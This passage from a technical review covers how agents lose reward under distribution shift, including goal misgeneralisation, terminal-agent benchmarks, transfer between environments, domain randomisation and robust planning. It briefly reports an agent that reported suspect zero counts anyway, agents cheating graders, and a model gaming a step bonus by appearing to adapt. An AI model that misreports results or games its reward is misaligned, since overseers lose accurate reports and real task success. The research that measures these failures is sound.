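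where p is the original probability of a next state, |S| is the number of states, δ is a random number drawn separately for each next state, and Σδ is the sum of these numbers. The standard deviation of δ was 0.1 in the low-noise games and 0.5 in the high-noise ones. The noise makes transitions possible that the rules forbid, such as a ghost jumping across the maze. If negative probabilities count as zero and the game has many states, about 4% of steps lead to a forbidden state at low noise and 17% at high noise. These figures are also approximately the total variation between the old and new transition kernels.

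Bono and colleagues then compared two kinds of agent in the noisy games. One had trained in the noisy game and the other in the original game without noise. Both earned less as the noise increased. In many of the 60 game variants, however, the agent trained without noise earned more than the one trained under the test conditions. The same happened when, instead of adding noise, they let the ghosts teleport.

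An agent that trained in the noisy game and still came second there had failed to find the best policy for that game, so the result doesn't mean that a shift improves a policy. A plausible reason for the failure is that noise makes it harder to learn which actions lead to reward, as random interference may have done in Qian and colleagues' tests.

Training without noise worked best when agents trained with and without noise had tried much the same actions in the same states. When their experience differed more, the agent trained in the noisy game tended to do better. This relationship resembles the effect of coverage and was modest, with a rank correlation of 0.43 for Pac-Man and 0.26 for Pong. All the main results come from agents that store a separate value for each state and action in a table, so they may not carry over to large neural networks.

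### Keeping the skill but pursuing the wrong goal

An agent can also lose its reward while remaining skilful. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) were the first to demonstrate this in experiments, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They used CoinRun, a Procgen game in which the player runs and jumps past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin worth 10 points, the only points in the game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training, but was somewhere else in the test.

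The agent still avoided the obstacles and enemies, but it usually ran past the coin to the end of the level. "Get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward throughout training, and going right was apparently easier to learn. The levels varied widely in other ways, so the agent learned to handle new obstacles but not to look for the coin. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, the agent missed it much less often.

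Goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent competently pursues the wrong goal, differs from a loss of capability, in which the agent gets stuck or acts senselessly. Both can reduce reward by the same amount, so researchers have to look at the agent's behaviour to tell them apart. One formal test compares how likely that behaviour would be if the agent were pursuing some goal with how likely it would be if the agent were following a fixed rule with no goal. In a small gridworld, the test gave a probability of more than 99.9% that a policy heading for the goal's old position was pursuing a goal. The probability was 7% for a policy that had memorised one route and moved at random elsewhere.

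An agent that skillfully pursues the wrong goal can do more damage than an incompetent one. Suppose a hospital robot earns 1 for bringing medicine to the right patient, loses 5 for giving it to the wrong one and earns 0 if it delivers nothing. In training, the right patient was always in the last room. If patients change rooms, a robot that gets lost earns 0, but one that still reaches the last room and gives the medicine to whoever is there loses 5. A robot that navigates more reliably would make this mistake more often. The CoinRun agent did no such damage only because nothing at the end of the level was harmful.

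Other experiments by Langosco and colleagues produced different wrong goals:

- An agent that had always found cheese in the upper right corner of a maze went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere.
- An agent trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time.
- An agent earned reward only for opening chests, each of which used up one key. In training, chests were twice as common as keys. When keys became twice as common as chests, it often collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although half the keys were useless.

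Identifying exactly which wrong goal an agent has learned can be difficult. The CoinRun agent had one part that chose actions and another that estimated future reward. The estimates were highest beside the wall at the end of the level. But when Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through that wall, it kept going right in all 114 runs in which it got there. The two parts had learned different substitutes for the coin, with the estimates tied to the wall and the actions to moving right.

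The same kind of failure occurs in robots. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead*, trained a policy on two groups of LIBERO tasks, one filmed only from the left and the other only from the right. When they swapped the camera views, the policy never completed the assigned task. Instead, it often carried out a task from the group it had seen from that side in training, scoring 0.73 on their measure of such substitutions. Someone looking only at the success rate might have concluded that the robot couldn't handle the new view.

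Kim and colleagues also trained a policy to separate information about the task from information about the camera and background. The policy had a success rate of 58% after the swap and a substitution score of 0.05.

### Predicting the goal from the training

If wrong goals come from training, knowing how an agent was trained should help predict them. In May 2026, Brown and Young tested this in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* with 298 agents in small mazes. Each agent learned to reach an object of a certain colour and shape, such as a red cross, and most then learned to reach a second object. Brown and Young then put each agent in mazes with two objects, using 276 different pairs, and recorded which object it reached first. Training had not rewarded choosing one object over the other in any of these pairs.

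The choices were still fairly consistent. Brown and Young used three-quarters of the pairs to give each object a score for each agent. These scores predicted the agent's preferred object in about 90% of the remaining pairs. The agents had therefore acquired something like a ranking of objects, including objects they had never encountered.

Brown and Young then predicted the choices from the training history alone. Their model describes an agent by ten numbers, one for each colour and shape, and simulates how each stage of training changes them. It has 57 fitted constants, which are the same for every agent. Some of these constants form a matrix A that measures how similar the network treats two features as being. If training starts from zero and continues until the numbers settle, the value of an object y after training on a goal g, as a share of the goal's own value, is

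(y·A·g)/(g·A·g).

For agents trained on a red cross, the fitted matrix gives a blue cross 63% of the goal's value and a red ring 25%. An agent choosing between them should therefore tend to go for the blue cross. Each object shares one feature with the red cross, so a measure that only counted shared features would rate them equally similar to it. These agents gave more weight to shape than to colour, whereas the agent that Langosco and colleagues tested preferred an object with the goal's colour to one with its shape.

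Agents also kept valuing the features of the first object after they learned to reach a second. If the two objects shared a feature, the agents valued it more strongly and learned less about the second object's other feature. But a version of the model that ignored the order of the stages predicted almost as well, so order explains only a small part of the differences between agents.

A model fitted only to agents trained in one stage also predicted the choices of agents trained in two stages better than the alternatives Brown and Young tried. This is evidence that wrong goals can be predictable in a simple setting. The study used one kind of network, one learning algorithm and mazes with a few coloured shapes. Predicting the goals of a system trained on a much wider range of tasks may be far harder.

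### Cliffs, slopes and plateaus

Reward can fall in different ways as a shift grows. Chen and colleagues tested each disturbance at three strengths. The table shows a model's success rate as a share of its usual rate.

| Disturbance and model | Mild | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant instructions, OpenVLA-OFT | 0.5% | near 0% | near 0% |
| Motion blur, OpenVLA-OFT | 60.5% | 28.6% | 2.2% |
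| Motion blur, pi0.5 | 67.0% | 35.6% | 0.5% |
| Motion blur, TBD-VLA | about 68% | about 68% | about 68% |

In the first row, adding one irrelevant clause to the instruction made OpenVLA-OFT fail almost every time, although five of the other six models kept 60% to 73% of their success. OpenVLA-OFT and pi0.5 also succeeded less often with each increase in motion blur. TBD-VLA lost about a third of its success under mild blur and almost nothing more as the blur grew. The results don't explain why mild blur reduced its success so much more than the next two increases did.

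How success declines depends on both the model and the disturbance. When commands to the robot arm arrived late, for example, all seven models declined gradually as the delay grew. At a delay of five time steps, they succeeded 16% to 45% as often as usual.

Performance can drop suddenly when success requires staying within some tolerance. Suppose a gripper always closes at the same memorised point and can pick up an object up to three centimetres away. It always picks up an object that has moved two centimetres and never one that has moved four. This could explain the sudden failures that Zhou and colleagues saw when they moved objects. But if the displacements are spread evenly between zero and six centimetres, the gripper succeeds half the time, and this average doesn't show the sudden drop.

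When only the mix of environments changes, average return always changes linearly with the proportions. If a robot succeeds in 95% of runs with objects in their usual places and in none with moved objects, its average success is 95% × (1 − x), where x is the share of runs with moved objects. At x = 0.3 it is 66.5%. A slow decline in this average gives an engineer some warning that moved objects are becoming more common. If instead every object drifts gradually from its usual place, success may stay near 95% until the displacement exceeds the gripper's tolerance and then fall to zero.

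## Experiments with language-model agents

A language-model agent can change its behaviour during a run even if its parameters are frozen, because the model reads what has happened so far before each action. An unexpected error can lead it to try something else. Experiments on these agents therefore measure how much reward they lose and also test whether they detect a change in the environment and find another way to do the task.

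*When Successful Strategies Fail* (Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) studied terminal agents, which carry out tasks by typing commands on a Linux computer. Each task has an instruction, an environment (files, programs and settings) and an automatic grader that checks the result.

### Breaking one assumption

A successful run usually depends on things that the instruction never mentioned. For example, an agent may save its report in a folder that happens to allow writing. Singh and colleagues built software called AGNI that finds such an assumption and breaks it without making the task impossible. It uses GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model from April 2026, at every stage:

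1. The model attempts a task eight times. AGNI keeps the task if at least one attempt succeeds.
2. The model reads the attempts and lists the assumptions behind them. These concern what the agent expects to find, which tools it can use, what the system permits and how the system responds to commands.
3. The model proposes changes that would each break one assumption, then edits the environment to make them. The instruction and the standard for success stay the same.
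4. AGNI keeps a changed task only if the original reference solution now fails, a revised solution passes, and at least one of eight new attempts by GPT-5.5 also passes.
5. The model reads the new attempts. AGNI rejects the task if any attempt passed without adapting or tried to cheat the grader.

In one task, the agent has to count the lines in some log files that contain the words "ERROR", "WARNING" and "INFO". The changed environment stores the same text in a different encoding, which puts a zero byte between the letters. A standard search then reports zero matches, with no error message. One agent, running on GPT-5.4-mini, inspected the bytes, decoded the files and counted correctly. Another, running on the larger GPT-5.5, found the zero counts suspicious but repeated the search and reported them anyway.

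### Seven models on changed tasks

Singh and colleagues applied AGNI to three task sets and ran seven models five times on each task. The table shows success rates, in per cent, on the original and changed versions.

| Model | Endless Terminals (140 pairs) | TB-Lite (118 pairs) | Terminal-Bench 2 (87 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0 → 74.5 | 93.2 → 71.7 | 88.8 → 79.7 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5 → 61.9 | 65.0 → 39.5 | 75.9 → 46.6 |
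| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7 → 74.7 | 83.6 → 58.3 | 73.8 → 61.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4 → 74.2 | 70.2 → 49.3 | 66.0 → 54.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6 → 29.4 | 52.7 → 17.6 | 28.0 → 13.3 |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9 → 35.5 | 48.3 → 16.6 | 40.0 → 16.6 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5 → 23.6 | 32.4 → 10.3 | 21.1 → 6.9 |
| Average | 84.1 → 53.4 | 63.6 → 37.6 | 56.2 → 39.8 |

The average adaptation gap, the success rate on the original tasks minus the rate on the changed ones, was 30.7, 26.0 and 16.5 points. A script that replayed the reference solution would have fallen from 100% to zero, because AGNI kept only changes that made this solution fail. The agents did much better than such a script, keeping between 59% and 71% of their average success. Every changed task remained solvable, so the gap reflects regret rather than a reduction in the available reward.

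Success on the original tasks did not reliably predict success on the changed ones. GPT-5.4-mini beat Kimi-2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the original Endless Terminals tasks but scored at least 12 points lower than either on the changed versions. A small drop in points can also be a large proportional loss. Mistral-Large-3 lost only 14 points on Terminal-Bench 2, but that was two-thirds of its original success rate.

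AGNI selected changes that break a known strategy, so these gaps don't show how much agents would lose under ordinary drift. If a routine software update broke an agent's strategy in 2% of its tasks, a loss of 30.7 points on those tasks would lower its overall success by only about 0.6 points. GPT-5.5, acting as a judge, rated 72% of the changes 4 or 5 out of 5 for plausibility, but this rating doesn't measure how often such changes happen.

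The selection also affects the comparison between models. The changes target GPT-5.5's strategies, but GPT-5.5 still had to be able to solve the changed tasks sometimes. The other models used the changed part of the environment in at least 90% of runs, so the changes were relevant to them too. The newest model tested dates from July 2026, so the results may understate what later agents can do.

### From noticing a change to working around it

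Singh and colleagues tested how much of the loss came from not knowing about the change by describing the change in the instruction without saying how to respond. On Endless Terminals, this recovered 59% to 82% of the gap, depending on the model, with an average of 71.7%. The rest of the gap reflects how hard the changed tasks were even for an agent that knew what had changed.

Agents that didn't receive this description often noticed that something was wrong. GPT-5.5 read the run records and judged how far each agent had got. The table compares two models that noticed the change about equally often.

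| Stage reached | GPT-5.5 | Grok-4.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised that something was unexpected | 80.6% | 80.0% |
| Identified the cause | 78.5% | 55.3% |
| Found a way around it | 77.5% | 47.1% |

Grok-4.20 repeated a failed approach at least once in 41% of its runs, compared with 10% for GPT-5.5. In one typical failure, GPT-5.4-mini tried to start a server with a command that the changed environment blocked. It kept trying variations that used the same command and never got the server running. In another run, the same model read the log, identified the blocked command and started the server without it.

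Agents that found a workaround also completed the task more often when they had diagnosed the problem. GPT-OSS-120B completed 64% of the tasks in which it identified the cause before working around the problem, but only 22% of those in which it found a workaround without identifying the cause. This doesn't prove that diagnosis caused the difference, since some changes to the environment may be easier both to diagnose and to work around.

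More reasoning before each action helped some models. Raising GPT-5.4-mini's reasoning effort from low to high increased its success on changed tasks from 41.5% to 61.9% and narrowed its gap from 44.0 to 32.6 points. Kimi-2.6 did best on changed tasks at medium effort. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the smallest gap on Endless Terminals with its reasoning mode switched off, so a model can adapt well without extra reasoning.

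### Useful information that agents ignore

An agent can also miss an unexpected change that would help it. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) added a complete solution to the agent's environment for each task. In two benchmarks, the solution was a file in the working folder. In AppWorld, a set of everyday tasks such as managing email, it was a command documented as returning the complete solution. The table shows the range across three models.

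| Benchmark | Runs in which the agent saw the solution | Runs in which it opened or used the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| AppWorld | 91–100% | 0.3–6% |

With the solution available, GPT-OSS-120B's success rate on AppWorld rose only from 40.5% to 43.1%. Its regret grew even though its reward didn't fall, as with the machine that kept running in fast mode after careful mode began to yield more reward.

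The agents seem to have overlooked the solution, rather than avoided it because they suspected a trap or thought that using it would be cheating. Engländer and colleagues used another model to check the agents' written reasoning after each sighting and found no case of suspicion. GPT-OSS-120B stated a preference for its own approach in at most 5% of the runs in which it ignored the solution. On SWE-Bench, its reasoning didn't mention the solution in 97% of such runs. Written reasoning can leave things out, but a second test supports the same conclusion. When GPT-OSS-120B first saw the file on Terminal-Bench, it received a message asking whether anything it had observed might be relevant. Its use of the file rose from 37% to 53% of runs, and its success rate from 56% to 60%. An explicit instruction to run the file raised success to 82%.

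Habits from training may partly explain why agents don't use solutions they have seen. Adding a file-editing tool raised GPT-OSS-120B's success on SWE-Bench from 46.9% to 50.9%, but the share of runs in which it used the solution fell from 17.4% to 11.3%, even though it saw the solution almost equally often. Engländer and colleagues suggest that an agent with a familiar tool tends to apply it directly instead of examining its surroundings.

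They also fine-tuned one copy of a model on AppWorld tasks and another on a broader range of terminal tasks. On the ordinary version of AppWorld, the first copy succeeded more often on a single attempt (43.8% versus 34.7%). But over ten attempts, the copy with broader training solved slightly more of the tasks at least once (64.3% versus 62.0%). It also used the planted solutions more often. Narrow training seems to have made the model better at one way of doing the tasks and less likely to try others. Three further efforts to train agents to use unexpected information, including one that removed and restored files during a run, didn't increase their use of the planted solutions.

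The agents in AGNI's tasks noticed changes far more often than they acted on planted solutions, probably because a broken command usually stops an agent's plan, while an unexpected file doesn't. The log-file task shows how an agent can fail when a broken assumption doesn't stop its plan either.

### Training on changed environments

Singh and colleagues also tested whether training could reduce the adaptation gap. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 8,000 tasks. In some versions, AGNI had changed half of these tasks. They then tested the model on Endless Terminals tasks it had not trained on.

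| Training | Success on original tasks | Success on changed tasks | Share of success kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3% | 7.1% | 20% |
| Original tasks only | 56.9% | 11.1% | 20% |
| Half changed, based on different tasks | 56.2% | 27.6% | 49% |
| Half changed, based on the same tasks | 59.8% | 29.5% | 49% |
| As above, with a label for each action | 64.3% | 37.9% | 59% |

Ordinary training widened the gap between success on the original tasks and on changed tasks from 29.2 to 45.8 points, but only because success on the original tasks rose. The model kept the same share of its success after a change as it did before this training. Training on changed tasks more than doubled this share without lowering success on the original tasks.

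The last row comes from a model that had to label each action as executing, inspecting, diagnosing, revising or verifying, but was rewarded only for completing the task. Singh and colleagues then tried rewarding some of these steps directly. One version gave the model a small bonus for trying new fixes after it had labelled an action as diagnosis or revision. The model used these labels after 88% of failures, up from 32%, but its commands failed more often and its success on changed tasks dropped to 25.1%. It could earn the bonus by appearing to adapt, without solving more tasks.

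AGNI generated both the training and the test changes, so part of the improvement comes from practice with similar kinds of change. On the separate TB-Lite tasks, training on changed versions of the same tasks raised the success rate after a change only from 2.7% to 5.0%.

### Training in one environment and testing in another

A larger shift moves the agent to an environment with different observations, actions and goals. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained two sizes of Qwen2.5 by reinforcement learning in one of five text environments, then tested them in the other four. They compared each trained model with the same model before training, so a negative difference means that training made the model worse in the new environment.

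Training in one environment usually raised scores slightly in the others. Scores rose in 28 of the 40 combinations of model, training environment and test environment, and the average gain was 3.3 points for the smaller model and 3.4 for the larger one. Gains in the training environment itself were much larger, often more than 50 points. The biggest gain in another environment came after the larger model trained on SearchQA, where it answered questions with a search engine. Its score in WebShop, a simulated online shop, rose from 28.59 to 47.07, plausibly because it had learned to search for key details instead of pasting the whole request into the search box.

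Training on BabyAI, a grid world, cut the larger model's WebShop score from 28.59 to 10.25. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues think the model came to rely on this list and then struggled to produce valid actions without it. Further training on BabyAI also lowered the WebShop score of a model first trained on a crafting game, from 38.3 to 23.0. But the smaller model's WebShop score rose from 15.30 to 28.36 after the same training, so dependence on the list can't be the whole explanation.

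Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, found mostly negative transfer. They trained Llama-3.1-8B in one of four environments and tested it in the others. The environments were WebShop, the household simulator ALFWorld, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and the simulated laboratory SciWorld. The study by Xi and colleagues also includes the first two. Success in the other environments fell in 16 of 18 comparisons.

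Differences between the starting models may explain part of the disagreement. In one set of tests, Liu and colleagues first trained a model briefly on WebShop, which raised its success rate there from near zero to 34.4%. Training it on ALFWorld then cut that rate to 15.2%. This model had a recently learned skill to lose, whereas Xi and colleagues' starting models had no such extra training.

Liu and colleagues also looked for properties of a training environment that predict how well a model keeps its abilities in other environments. They measured information richness by the average length of an observation, and planning complexity by the average length of a run, counting each failed run as 50 steps. The table uses a second starting model, which was first trained on examples from WebShop, ALFWorld and SciWorld.

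| Training environment | Characters per observation | Steps per run | Gain in training environment | Average fall in the other three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 | 20.2 points | 2.2 points |
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 | 35.7 points | 3.7 points |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 | 28.7 points | 4.7 points |
| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 | 60.6 points | 6.7 points |

Training on the two environments with both long observations and long runs harmed performance in other environments least. Realism and similarity of the text predicted the harm less well. ALFWorld resembles SciWorld, since both involve moving and using objects in rooms, but training on ALFWorld reduced success in SciWorld from 18.0% to 10.0%. Training on Sokoban, an abstract puzzle, reduced it only to 13.0%.

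With only four environments, many other properties could produce the same ranking, and Liu and colleagues call their evidence "indicative rather than conclusive". For example, models may forget more when they learn more, since training on ALFWorld produced both the largest gain and the largest fall elsewhere. When the researchers trained longer on Sokoban, the gain there rose to 68.4 points and the average fall elsewhere grew from 3.7 to 4.7 points. That fall was still smaller than for ALFWorld but about the same as for WebShop, so the amount of training accounts for some of the difference.

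Another experiment by Liu and colleagues gives stronger evidence about the effect of information. In half of the training runs, they added irrelevant text, such as a description of a monitor showing a shopping page, to the observations. They kept the tasks and rewards the same. Training with the added text raised success rates in other environments in 11 of 15 comparisons and lowered them in three. For example, the second starting model succeeded in 25.8% of ALFWorld tasks after training on WebShop with the added text, and in 17.0% after training without it.

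Step-by-step reasoning mattered more in some cases. When the same starting model trained on ALFWorld, its success rate in WebShop was 30.5% if it wrote out its reasoning and 1.0% if it did not. This weakness can be missed when agents are tested only in the training environment. With the first starting model, training without reasoning produced a slightly larger gain in ALFWorld.

### Mild and severe losses

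Some changes to the environment hardly reduce an agent's reward. In *Large Language Models for Sequential Decision-Making*, Zhang, Aghaei and Saghafian (2026) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B to manage a simulated energy store. At each step, the agent could either charge the store for a small penalty or work, which earned more reward when the store was fuller but could drain it. The probability that an action changed the energy level was between 0.5 and 1 in training and between 0.3 and 0.5 in the test. Before each test task, the model saw two demonstrations by the best policy for that task, so it could adjust without further training, which is also an aim of meta-reinforcement learning.

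In the test, the model fell short of the best possible reward by 0%, 6% and 7% in runs of 5, 10 and 15 steps. These figures are its total shortfall, including any not caused by the shift. Under training conditions the shortfall was larger, at 3%, 15% and 15%, perhaps because the energy level changed less often in the test, which made the tasks easier. In a version with unreliable energy readings, the shortfall stayed around 10% whether the readings became more or less accurate than in training.

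The size of a change doesn't explain why these losses were so much smaller than those in AGNI's tasks. One of AGNI's changes added a single invisible character to the first line of a script, which stopped the script from starting directly. Zhang and colleagues also trained a model to find hidden goals in a ten-by-ten grid. When they tested it on 20 goal positions that never occurred in training, it still earned about 95% of the best possible reward.

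Information about the change made a large difference in both studies. The demonstrations in the grid showed the model where each new goal was, and agents in AGNI's disclosed version were told what had changed. In the five-step energy tasks, replacing the expert demonstrations with random behaviour raised the shortfall from about 3% to about 20%, even under training conditions.

The loss also depends on whether the change affects something the policy uses, which policy-dependent distances between environments take into account. AGNI chose its changes for this reason. In the energy tasks, the actions kept their meaning and only their probabilities changed, so a policy suited to one task may do fairly well in the next. The larger model that trained on BabyAI may have lost reward in WebShop because a list it had learned to use was missing.

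None of these studies tested the same agent while varying the information it receives separately from the part of the environment that changes, so it remains unclear which of the two matters more. A direct test would break the same assumption once with an error message and once silently, then compare how much reward the agent loses.

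## What lets an agent keep its reward

A designer who expects the environment to change can train the policy in more varied environments, choose a policy that does well in the worst plausible environment, or build an agent that works out which environment it is in.

### Wider training

Domain randomisation trains a policy in many versions of a simulator. At the start of each run, the simulator draws new values for properties such as friction, mass, sensor noise or lighting, and the learning algorithm looks for a policy with a high average return across these versions. *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025) states that this works only if the randomised range includes the true dynamics of the environment where the policy will be used.

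*What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026) describes an early success from 2017, in which researchers trained a vision system only on synthetic images with random textures, lighting and camera positions. The system located real objects with an error of about 1.5 centimetres, which was small enough for a robot to grasp them. A later version of the method widened the ranges of random variation as the policy improved, and trained a robot hand to handle a real Rubik's Cube. For a four-legged robot, however, randomising the dynamics wasn't enough. Engineers first had to model the motors more accurately, then randomise only what was still uncertain.

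*GzDRL* (2026) reports a small test with a simulated quadrotor balancing a pendulum. One policy trained with fixed physical properties, and another trained with mass, inertia and motor response times that varied by up to 10% either way. Across 1,000 runs with varied properties, the first policy averaged a score of 440 and the second 643, although the second had scored slightly lower in training (398 against 428). Scores varied widely between runs. The test also covered only the kind of variation that the second policy had trained on, so it doesn't show how either policy would perform under other changes.

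Covering the real environment may not be enough, because training maximises an average. Suppose a simulator of the two-action machine draws the failure probability of fast mode, δ, evenly from 0 to some maximum δ_max, and the agent can't observe it. The average return of "fast" is then

100 · ln(1 + 99δ_max)/(99δ_max).

This average stays above 80, the return of "careful", until δ_max reaches about 0.0054. With δ_max = 0.004, "fast" averages 84, so training selects it. If the real machine has δ = 0.004, "fast" earns only 71.6. The training range included the real machine, but most of the simulated machines were safer. *Physical AI* (2026) similarly warns that a range containing the true value is of little use if almost no probability lies near it.

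With δ_max = 0.02, training selects "careful", which gives up 20 points if the real machine never fails. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) describes the same loss in robots, where a policy trained across very different dynamics may be cautious even under ordinary conditions and may lose the precision needed for fast movements. It recommends measuring the real robot first and randomising only the properties that remain uncertain. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025) analyses a way to automate this by fitting the range of simulator settings to recorded data from the real environment. Such data can correct a simulator but can't reveal later changes in the environment.

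More variation can also make learning harder. *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (2026) compared three learning algorithms with no randomisation and with four increasing levels of it. Performance under changed dynamics didn't rise steadily as randomisation increased, and the best level depended on the task and the algorithm. Training on AGNI's changed tasks, another way to widen training, helped much less on a separate set of tasks.

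### Planning for the worst case

A robust decision process replaces the average with a minimum. Let M₀ be the training environment, d a distance between environments and ρ a radius chosen by the designer. The robust policy is

π_robust = argmax over π of [ min over M with d(M, M₀) ≤ ρ of J(π; M) ].

The inner minimum is a policy's return in the worst environment within the radius. The outer maximum selects the policy whose worst return is highest. If the deployment environment is within the radius, this robust policy earns at least its worst return.

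For the two-action machine, suppose that distance is the largest one-step total variation and that the designer knows that only fast mode can fail. The worst environment within radius ρ then has failure rate δ = ρ. The worst return of "fast" is its return at that failure rate, while "careful" always earns 80.

| Radius ρ | Worst return of "fast" | Worst return of "careful" | Robust choice | Cost if nothing changes |
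|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 91.0 | 80 | Fast | 0 |
| 0.003 | 77.1 | 80 | Careful | 20 |
| 0.01 | 50.3 | 80 | Careful | 20 |
| 0.1 | 9.2 | 80 | Careful | 20 |

The choice changes at ρ of about 0.0025, the failure rate at which the two modes earn the same. Any larger radius selects "careful".

Choosing "careful" lowers the return by 20 points if fast mode never fails and raises it by 29.7 points if fast mode fails 1% of the time. If those are the only two possibilities, "careful" has the higher average return only when the 1% failure rate has a probability above 40%. The max-min formula does not use these probabilities, so with a radius of 0.01 it selects "careful" even if the probability of a 1% failure rate is one in a million.

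A less cautious rule picks the mode whose largest regret is smallest. Careful mode's largest regret is 20, which occurs when the machine never fails. Fast mode's largest regret exceeds 20 only when ρ is above about 0.0067, so this rule keeps the machine in fast mode for longer.

The result also depends on which changes the designer considers possible. If careful mode could fail at the same rate as fast mode, the worst returns at ρ = 0.01 would be 50.3 for "fast" and 40.2 for "careful". "Fast" would then be the robust choice at every radius, because it earns more per step and is no more likely to fail.

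### Identifying the environment in use

An agent that can tell which environment it is in can use a different policy in each. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) describes an agent that assigns a probability to each combination of current state and possible shift, and updates these probabilities as it acts. The paper proves that the best achievable value, as a function of these probabilities, has the same mathematical form as in an ordinary partially observable MDP, so standard planning methods still apply. The agent can recognise only the shifts its model includes.

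How much an agent gains from knowing a machine's type depends on how it learns the type. Suppose again that 60% of machines are sound and 40% are fragile, with δ = 0.1. Always running fast averages 63.7, and always running carefully earns 80. An agent that knew each machine's type would average 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 80 = 92. But it can't safely learn the type by running the machine, because the only sign of fragility is a permanent failure. If a test took five steps, earned nothing and revealed the type, the agent would average 0.99⁵ × 92 = 87.5. The test is worthwhile if it takes at most 13 steps.

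Meta-reinforcement learning trains an agent on many tasks to teach it how to explore and adapt to new ones. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, applied it to Qwen3-4B, a small language model. The agent gets up to three attempts at each task, all from the same starting point. After a failed attempt, it writes a reflection on what went wrong and reads it before trying again. During training, rewards from later attempts also count toward earlier ones, with a discount factor of 0.6 per attempt, so a failed attempt can still be worth making if it reveals something useful. The model's parameters stay fixed after training.

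They trained agents on four kinds of household task in ALFWorld and tested them on two others, cooling an object and placing two objects. The table shows success rates.

| Task | Untrained model | Ordinary reinforcement learning | Meta-reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick and place | 91.9% | 95.5% | 97.7% |
| Examine in light | 52.9% | 83.0% | 100.0% |
| Clean and place | 48.4% | 67.9% | 90.2% |
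| Heat and place | 44.8% | 86.6% | 89.5% |
| Cool and place (unseen) | 42.8% | 58.1% | 81.0% |
| Pick two and place (unseen) | 21.2% | 36.0% | 50.2% |

Meta-reinforcement learning beat ordinary reinforcement learning by about 23 and 14 points on the unseen tasks. It also led by 22 points on cleaning tasks, which both agents had practised, so part of its advantage isn't specific to unfamiliar tasks. Average success fell by 36 points from familiar to unseen tasks after ordinary training and by 29 points after meta-reinforcement learning. Both falls are probably due in part to the unseen tasks being harder, because the untrained model also did worse on them.

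The agent with this ability fails more often on its first attempt. In the game MineSweeper, it won 44.1% of games on the first attempt, compared with 52.0% for the best agent with ordinary training. Within three attempts, it won 74.4%, compared with 55.1% for the other agent. Training took about twice as long because the attempts at a task have to run one after another. Each new attempt began from the original starting point, so mistakes did no lasting damage. An agent with only one attempt has no later attempt in which to use what it learned.

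### Low regret and causal models

An agent that adapts well to many changes must have learned something about how its environment works. Richens and Everitt (2024) made this claim precise and proved it in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*.

A causal model consists of a graph, with an arrow from each variable to every variable it directly affects, and the probabilities of each variable's values given its direct causes. For example, an overheated motor may switch on a warning lamp. Records of the motor and the lamp could fit a model in which the motor switches on the lamp, and also one in which the lamp heats the motor. The two models predict different results if someone disconnects the lamp.

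Disconnecting the lamp is an intervention, an outside change to how a variable gets its value. A local intervention changes a variable using a rule that doesn't depend on any other variable, such as fixing its value or moving every object one metre to the left. A mixture of interventions applies one intervention picked at random from several, each with a given probability.

Let M_σ be the environment after intervention σ. Suppose that for every mixture of local interventions, the agent has a policy π_σ with regret of at most η:

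J(π_σ; M_σ) ≥ J(π*_σ; M_σ) − η,

where π*_σ is the best policy for M_σ. If η = 0, the agent's policies determine the causal graph and all the probabilities for the variables that affect its reward, directly or indirectly. If η is small, they determine an approximate model whose errors grow in proportion to η, though it may omit weak causal links. Conversely, Richens and Everitt prove that an approximate causal model is enough to find policies with low regret.

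The proof recovers the model from the points at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose an agent has to run or stop the motor. Running earns 1 more than stopping if the motor is cool and 1 less if it is overheated. An experimenter wants to know p, the probability that the motor is overheated when the lamp is off, and knows that p is below one half.

1. The experimenter forces the lamp off. The average advantage of running is (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p, which is positive, so the agent runs the motor.
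2. The experimenter forces the motor to overheat. The advantage is now −1, so the agent stops it.
3. The experimenter carries out the first intervention with probability q and the second with probability 1 − q, and tells the agent q but not the outcome. The advantage is q(1 − 2p) − (1 − q) = 2q(1 − p) − 1.
4. The experimenter raises q until the agent switches from stopping to running. The advantage is zero at that point, so p = 1 − 1/(2q). If the agent switches at q = 0.625, p is 0.2.

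The experimenter then repeats the procedure with the lamp forced on. If the agent again switches at 0.625, the lamp has no effect on the motor. Similar tests on other variables fill in the rest of the graph. An agent with regret of up to 0.08 could switch anywhere between 0.575 and 0.675, so the experimenter would learn only that p is between about 0.13 and 0.26.

The theorem makes several assumptions:

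- The agent's decision affects its reward without changing the environment. This excludes most reinforcement learning tasks, but Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, prove a version for agents whose actions do change it.
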